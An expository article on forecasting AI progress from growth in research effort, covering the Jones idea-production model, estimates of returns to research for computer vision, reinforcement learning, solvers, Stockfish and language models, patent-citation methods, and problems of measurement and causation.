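A topic can stop growing while its technology improves. Papers on neural machine translation at ACL peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been roughly flat since 2022. Over the same period, researchers moved to general language models, which can also translate. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that translation papers would stop growing without learning anything about how good machine translation would become.

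## From research effort to rates of progress

To turn a forecast of research effort into a forecast of AI progress, an analyst needs to know how much faster AI improves when more people work on it. Economists have a standard model of this relationship. Applying it to a sub-field requires measuring how fast research effort and algorithmic efficiency grow. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a method needs less computing power to reach the same performance.

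### A model of research

The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. For a sub-field of AI, it is

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- **A** is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same accuracy with half the computing power, A doubles.
- **R** is research effort.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant that depends on the units of A and R.
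- **λ** (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate of A. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises it by only 41%, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- **β** (beta) is how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces. If β is 0, progress never gets harder.

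When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side of the equation is constant, so the right side must be constant too. In logarithms, this means that

λ × ln R − β × ln A = constant

A constant has a growth rate of zero, so λ × (growth of R) − β × (growth of A) = 0. Rearranging gives

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research. If it is 2 and effort grows by 10% a year, efficiency grows by 20% a year. An analyst can estimate the ratio by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, without knowing λ or β.

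In this model, the steady rate of progress depends on how fast effort grows, not on how large it is. When λ = β = 1, for example, effort and efficiency can both grow steadily by 10% a year. If the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then keeps growing by 10%, efficiency at first grows by 20% a year. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, and growth gradually returns to 10%. Efficiency ends up twice as high as it would have been without the extra researchers. If effort stops growing, progress slows year after year.

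A sub-field with a large share of publications does not necessarily advance faster than one with a small share. Growth in research effort predicts the rate of progress better than publication share does, provided that the sub-field is close to steady growth and the returns to research are known.

### Estimates for four areas of software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied the model to computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older kinds of software: SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming solvers, which find the best solution to problems such as scheduling under constraints. They measured effort by the number of different authors in OpenAlex who had published on each subject, and took efficiency growth from earlier studies of each area.

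| Area | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Growth in authors a year (implied) | Simple ratio | Median estimate of returns | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 0.08 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
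| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 0.07 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Growth rates in this section are logarithmic unless given as percentages or multiples. The simple ratio is efficiency growth divided by author growth, so the author growth in the table follows from the other two columns. For reinforcement learning, efficiency means how little experience a system needs to learn a task, not how little computing power it needs.

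The median estimates come from a Bayesian analysis that starts with a broad range of plausible values for λ and β, allows for random variation in progress, and narrows the range using the data. Before seeing any data, Erdil and colleagues put 90% probability on returns between about 0.03 and 37. Each area supplied a single observation, the total gain in efficiency over the period. This narrowed the range for λ/β considerably, but λ and β themselves remained very uncertain. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02.

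For computer vision, the close match between the simple ratio and the Bayesian median only weakly supports either estimate. This is because the Bayesian analysis started by assuming that steady growth in both effort and efficiency was typical, and the simple ratio is correct under steady growth.

The count of authors is a bigger problem. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors of papers that OpenAlex labelled as both computer vision and deep learning. Growth of 0.64 a year over the decade would multiply the number of authors by almost 600. The number of people working on computer vision cannot have grown nearly that much, so most of the increase must have come from vision researchers taking up deep learning and from a starting count near zero.

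Estimated returns are much higher with a broader measure of research effort. ETO's count of computer vision articles grew by 121% between 2017 and 2022, a log growth rate of 0.16 a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.16 gives returns of 5.8, four times the estimate in the table and far outside its 90% interval. This is not a better estimate, because it covers different years and counts articles instead of authors. But the difference shows that the interval leaves out a large source of uncertainty about whether the proxy measures the right effort.

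The output data are also rough. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Progress was much faster than that on some SAT problems and much slower on others.

Erdil and colleagues warn that their results depend on the choice of input, that they have too little data to show whether the model fits, and that their conclusions are tentative. The safest reading of the table is that the returns for vision and reinforcement learning are probably around 1 or 2, if the narrow author counts are a good measure of effort.

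### A chess engine with better data

Stockfish, a free chess program, has a much more detailed record. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest, so Erdil and colleagues could measure effort by the number of tests completed each day. For output, they had 255 measurements of playing strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted these to efficiency using the strength the program gains from faster hardware, where doubling computing power adds about 99 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess.

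Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, which gives a simple ratio of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full model to the whole series and estimated returns of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the simple method's result was too high by a factor of about three.

The fitted values help explain the gap. With returns of 0.825, effort that grows by 23% a year can sustain progress of only 19% a year. By this estimate, Stockfish was improving much faster than its steady rate, and progress would slow even if testing kept growing at the same rate. The slowdown would take a long time because λ is only 0.39 and effort grows slowly. An analyst who used the simple ratio would mistake this temporary fast progress for high returns to research.

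Stockfish also allows a test of whether effort matters at all. If λ were 0, progress would be unrelated to the number of tests. Erdil and colleagues rejected this (p = 0.004). They then fitted two versions of the model to the first 80% of the data, one with λ set to 0 and one with λ estimated. The version that included effort made the remaining 20% about 16 times as likely as the version without it did, which they describe as only a slight advantage. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the first part included a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a neural network.

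The same test failed for the US economy, even though the data run from 1948 to 2014. The estimated number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose so steadily that their correlation was 0.974. The two series are therefore about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations would be. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that the number of researchers had no effect (p = 0.13).

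The simple ratio works best when effort and progress both grow steadily, but steady growth also makes it hardest to tell whether the two are related. Erdil and colleagues argue that before anyone uses a measure of effort for predictions, it should pass the test that the US data failed, and that many measures fail it in practice.

### What happens to errors in the proxy

If efficiency doubles every nine months, it grows by ln 2 ÷ 0.75 = 0.92 a year. If effort grows by 0.30 a year, the returns to research are 0.92 ÷ 0.30 = 3.1. Suppose an analyst measures effort by counting papers, and the count grows by 0.40 a year because each researcher is writing more papers. The analyst would then estimate returns of 0.92 ÷ 0.40 = 2.3, which is a quarter too low.

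The forecast can still be right. If the paper count continues to grow by 0.40, the analyst predicts progress of 2.3 × 0.40 = 0.92, the same as someone who knew the true effort. The analyst's estimate of returns is too low and the estimate of effort growth is too high by the same factor, so the two errors cancel as long as paper growth keeps overstating effort growth by that factor.

| Future growth of effort | Future growth of paper count | Predicted progress | Progress with true effort data |
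|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40, as before | 0.92 (doubling in 9 months) | 0.92 (9 months) |
| 0.30 | 0.50, as researchers write even more papers | 1.16 (7 months) | 0.92 (9 months) |
| 0.30 | 0.20, as companies publish less | 0.46 (18 months) | 0.92 (9 months) |

Mixing proxies causes the same kind of error. An analyst who multiplies the returns of 2.3 from the paper count by the 0.30 growth of a staff headcount will predict progress of 0.69, or a doubling every 12 months.

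A constant error cancels completely only if effort keeps growing at the same rate or the error is proportional. Suppose growth in effort halves to 0.15, so that true progress eventually falls to 0.46. If the paper count always grows a third faster than effort, it will grow by 0.20, and the forecast will be correct. If it always grows by 0.10 more than effort, it will grow by 0.25, and the analyst will predict 0.58.

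In the first row of the table, where the growth of effort does not change, the analyst could have reached 0.92 just by extending the past trend in efficiency. Effort data improve a forecast only when that growth changes, so they are most useful at turning points such as a funding boom or a mass move into a new topic. The number of papers per researcher and the share of work that researchers publish are also likely to change at those times.

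### Adding computing power to effort

Author counts leave out the computing power that researchers use. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, included both, using a formula that economists often apply to factories:

output = productivity × computing power^0.20 × labour^0.80

By this formula, 10% more computing power raises output by about 2%, and 10% more labour raises it by about 8%. Douglas and Verstyuk set the exponent for labour to the share of value that US research and development companies pay to their employees, about 80%, and assigned the rest to computing. They did not estimate either exponent from data on AI. Their method is valid if companies choose the most profitable mix of labour and computing and pay for each according to what it contributes.

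The formula offers a simple explanation of why AI papers and patents have doubled only every ten years, while computing power has doubled roughly every two. With an exponent of 0.2, output doubles every ten years if computing power doubles every two. This simplified calculation leaves out growth in labour, which the full version includes.

The formula accounted for 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents, with only the average level of productivity fitted to each series. It accounted for 66% in image classification and 71% in language modelling, from only 12 and 9 observations respectively. The strong fits for papers and patents are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem, since almost any inputs that grew at about the right average rate over several decades would fit well.

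Benchmark results improved much faster than the formula predicts, doubling every two and a half to three years on the scales that Douglas and Verstyuk used. One likely reason is their measure of computing, which covers all US investment in computers and assumes that AI's share of it stayed constant. Nvidia's revenue, a rough guide to computing for AI, rose from 3% of that investment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If computing power for AI research grew as fast as the computing used to train leading models, it doubled every six months over that period. The formula would then predict that output doubled every two and a half years from computing alone, which is close to the benchmark results but far faster than the growth in papers.

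Douglas and Verstyuk treat papers as an output of research, while Erdil and colleagues use papers' authors to measure its input. Treating papers as an output avoids assuming that they track effort, but Douglas and Verstyuk's labour series counts everyone in the United States who works as a computer systems analyst or computer scientist. They argue that this doesn't matter if AI researchers are a constant fraction of the total. If that fraction has grown, the mismatch is a problem for the same reason that a changing error in a paper count is.

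The 80% share for labour is also hard to apply to today's AI companies. In Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, computing made up nearly three quarters of combined spending on research computing and staff. By Douglas and Verstyuk's reasoning, the exponent for computing at such companies would be over 0.7 instead of 0.2.

### Weighting people and computing by what they cost

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine the inputs into one measure of effort, with weights based on spending:

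growth of effort = sum of (share of spending × growth) over all inputs

Their inputs are human researchers, the computing power that experiments use, and the computing power that runs AI systems as research assistants. The weights are based on the idea that a company that spends well will shift money between inputs until an extra dollar on any of them buys the same amount of research. If computing then takes 60% of the budget, a 1% increase in computing raises total effort by 0.6%. If companies misjudge what each input is worth, the weights reflect those errors.

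This measure replaces the author count in the same model, and the returns to research are again the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues use an earlier estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues set the growth of effort at threefold a year, so the returns are ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

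The actual spending shares are unknown, but they matter little here because staff and computing grew at similar rates. If staff doubled each year with a weight of 25%, and computing grew 3.3-fold with a weight of 75%, effort would grow by 1.07 a year and the returns would be 1.03. An analyst who counted only staff would estimate returns of 1.6.

Different estimates of progress change the result far more.

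| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain per year | Returns if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Training of small models | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Training of the largest models | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Earlier estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use | 3× | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

The first three rows cover only the initial training of a model on large amounts of text, while the last two include later improvements. The returns for language models could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 even if the growth of effort were known exactly.

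The growth of effort has also become harder to measure since companies began using AI agents to do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had risen 100-fold in six months. Even if this input has a weight of only 5%, a 100-fold rise adds 0.05 × ln 100 = 0.23 to the logarithm of effort, compared with about 0.52 from six months of threefold annual growth in all other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues left this input out of their calculation because its share of spending was probably still small when researchers measured the threefold gain in efficiency, but a forecast for 2027 would have to include it.

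If companies published their total research spending, there would be no need to weight each input separately. The growth of effort would be the growth of spending minus the average change in input prices. If spending grows by 1.10 in logarithms while average prices fall by 0.15, effort grows by 1.25. But no standard price index fits AI research, where computing gets cheaper while wages do not. When spending is already very high, extra money may also push up salaries or pay for less productive researchers, so doubling the budget can buy less than twice as much research.

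The spending approach is more convincing than author counts for language models at large companies, where computing is the main cost. It is much harder to use for comparing sub-fields, because companies do not publish how they divide computing power between, say, vision and robotics. Including computing could change the earlier estimates a great deal. For computer vision, author growth of 0.64 gave returns of 1.45. If computing for vision research had tripled each year and made up half of all spending, effort would have grown by 0.87 and returns would have been about 1.1.

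### Research activity on individual benchmarks

Effort and progress are easier to compare if both are measured on the same task. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) wanted to find out which jobs AI is most likely to affect. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, they measured research activity on 328 benchmarks, including standard data sets and competitions such as ImageNet for recognising photographs and RoboCup for robot football. AI specialists marked which of 14 cognitive abilities, such as visual processing or planning, a system needs for each benchmark. The team then calculated how much of the activity involved each ability.

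A simplified example has four equally active benchmarks. One requires visual processing, two require language comprehension, and one requires both visual processing and navigation. That makes five links between benchmarks and abilities. Visual processing and language comprehension each have two links, or 40% of the activity, and navigation has one, or 20%.

An earlier study used trends in benchmark scores to measure progress directly. Tolan and colleagues measured research activity instead, because scores often jump suddenly and a five-point gain may be a much bigger advance on one benchmark than on another. Activity is easier to compare across areas as different as speech recognition and game playing. They found that research was especially intense in visual and auditory processing and in the control of movement.

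Activity measures only the effort side of the model. Tolan and colleagues caution that activity is "not necessarily a good proxy of future AI progress", since breakthroughs don't always happen where researchers work hardest and a busy area may turn out to be a dead end. Activity can also fall once researchers have solved a benchmark. To estimate returns, an analyst would also need a comparable measure of efficiency for each benchmark, which few benchmarks have.

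### Improvement rates from patent citations

Another approach predicts a technology's rate of improvement from the position of its patents in the citation network, without measuring research effort. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) does this for almost the whole US patent system, using about 5 million patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015.

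Singh and colleagues first divided the patents into technologies. Patents at the time carried labels from both a US and an international classification, and the team looked for pairs of classes, one from each system, with many patents in common. For example, 20,575 patents were in both the US class for internal combustion engines and the international class for piston engines. After dropping overlaps that were too small or no larger than chance would produce, they had 1,757 technologies with at least 100 patents each, which together covered 97% of all the patents.

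They then measured each patent's centrality, meaning how often it lies on a chain of citations that connects other patents. To compare patents from different years and fields, they repeatedly shuffled the citations at random, within limits, and compared each patent's actual centrality with its centrality after shuffling. This gives every patent a score between 0 and 1. Central patents connect many earlier and later inventions, so a technology with many central patents may benefit from advances elsewhere.

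For each technology, the predicted rate comes from the average score X of its patents three years after they were granted:

improvement per year = e^(6.22 × X − 4.97) × a small statistical correction

Without the correction, an average score of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted rate of about 15% a year, and a score of 0.7 to about 54%. Each increase of 0.1 nearly doubles the rate. The predictions range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages networks of client and server computers.

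The validation uses 30 technologies whose performance researchers had measured over long periods. Centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, accounting for about 64% of the variation. This is a strong result for such a simple predictor, and the method is far better validated than any of the estimates of returns for AI. But the 30 technologies cover less than 15% of US patents, and researchers have rarely measured long-run improvement in software. Most of the technologies predicted to improve fastest are software, where the method has been tested least.

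Singh and colleagues also found that a technology's predicted rate of improvement had little to do with how many patents it had. This is consistent with the Jones model, in which the rate of progress during steady growth depends on how fast effort grows and not on its size. They also cite a finding that is a bigger challenge to the model, which is that some technologies improved at a steady exponential rate even when the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Either patents are a poor measure of effort, or much of the effort came from outside the technology.

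The method's main limitation for AI is its age. It needs both patent classifications, and the US one was last updated in May 2015, two years before the transformer was invented. A new version would need another way to define technologies, and it would still be affected by the uneven patenting of AI research.

### Does the effort cause the progress?

A ratio of two growth rates cannot show that one caused the other. Suppose cheaper chips make a sub-field more productive and also attract researchers to it. Authors and efficiency would rise together, and an analyst could calculate substantial returns to research even if the extra authors contributed nothing. Including computing power in the measure of effort, as Cunningham and colleagues do, deals with much of this problem. But because staff and computing have grown at similar rates, it can't show how much of the progress would remain if the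 number of researchers stopped growing. The best evidence would come from cases where only one of them changed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, though they note that this would be expensive. Asking managers what they would expect from twice the staff or twice the computing would be cheaper but less reliable.

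Success also attracts researchers. Deep learning's good results on image benchmarks persuaded many people to take it up, so some of the growth in authors is a result of progress. In an extreme case, efficiency might grow by 0.92 a year for reasons unrelated to the number of authors, and the number of authors might grow by 0.64 a year in response. The simple ratio would be 1.45, the same as in the table for computer vision, but paying for more researchers would not speed up progress.

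Economists usually deal with reverse causation by looking for an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing effort. Erdil and colleagues did not find a suitable one for Stockfish, so even their statistically significant result may overstate or understate the effect of effort. Narrow wins and losses in grant competitions might provide an instrument for an AI sub-field, if enough applicants worked on a problem with measurable progress. Checking whether effort rose before progress did is a weaker test, as it is for grants, because researchers may move into a sub-field early if they expect a breakthrough.

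Reverse causation is less damaging for a forecaster, because a stable relationship between the number of authors and progress can be useful whichever one causes the other. But if authors arrive only after progress has been made, their numbers give no advance warning of it. Someone deciding whether to fund more research also needs to know how much progress the extra researchers would cause.

Spillovers between sub-fields make it unclear whose effort to count. For example, vision researchers adopted the transformer from work on language. Suppose vision effort grows from 1,000 to 1,200 researchers while language effort grows from 1,000 to 3,000. If language research is half as useful to vision as vision research is, the effort behind progress in vision rises by 80%, from the equivalent of 1,500 vision researchers to 2,700. Counting only vision researchers would give an increase of 20%.

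A broader measure of effort includes more of these contributions but also counts researchers whose work has no effect on the sub-field. For chess engines, Erdil and colleagues could defend counting either only the people who build the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The two counts can grow at very different rates when a field is young. In a well-known study of research productivity, a team of economists gave up on measuring the returns to research on lighting because cheaper light had come from generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not assemble one series that covered all the relevant research.

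The best measure of research effort should predict progress most accurately, but one or two observations for each AI sub-field are too few to identify it. The practical alternative is to repeat a forecast with a narrow and a broad measure and check whether the conclusion changes.

The last difficulty is measuring output. Efficiency has a clear meaning only for a fixed task and a fixed level of performance, and AI researchers keep replacing their tasks. Once systems score almost perfectly on a benchmark, it can't measure further improvement. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 combinations of tasks and data sets, adding new ones as they appeared. This extends the series, but the index also rises when researchers invent new benchmarks, so part of its growth reflects research activity rather than better performance.

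Efficiency can also differ with scale. The estimates of 1.5-fold progress for small language models and 2.5-fold for the largest suggest that some new methods save computing power mainly in large models. A single figure for A hides this difference, and progress could slow if companies stopped building larger models, even if the number of researchers stayed the same. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI, lists the same simplification among its limitations.

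None of these studies estimates the returns to research for robotics or AI safety, which have no usable measure of progress. A robot's performance depends on its hardware and surroundings as well as its software, and safety researchers have no agreed equivalent of reaching the same accuracy with half the computing power. One could measure how efficiently a method blocks a fixed set of jailbreaks, but attackers would soon invent new ones. Analysts can estimate how fast effort in AI safety is growing, but they have no rate of progress to divide by that growth rate.
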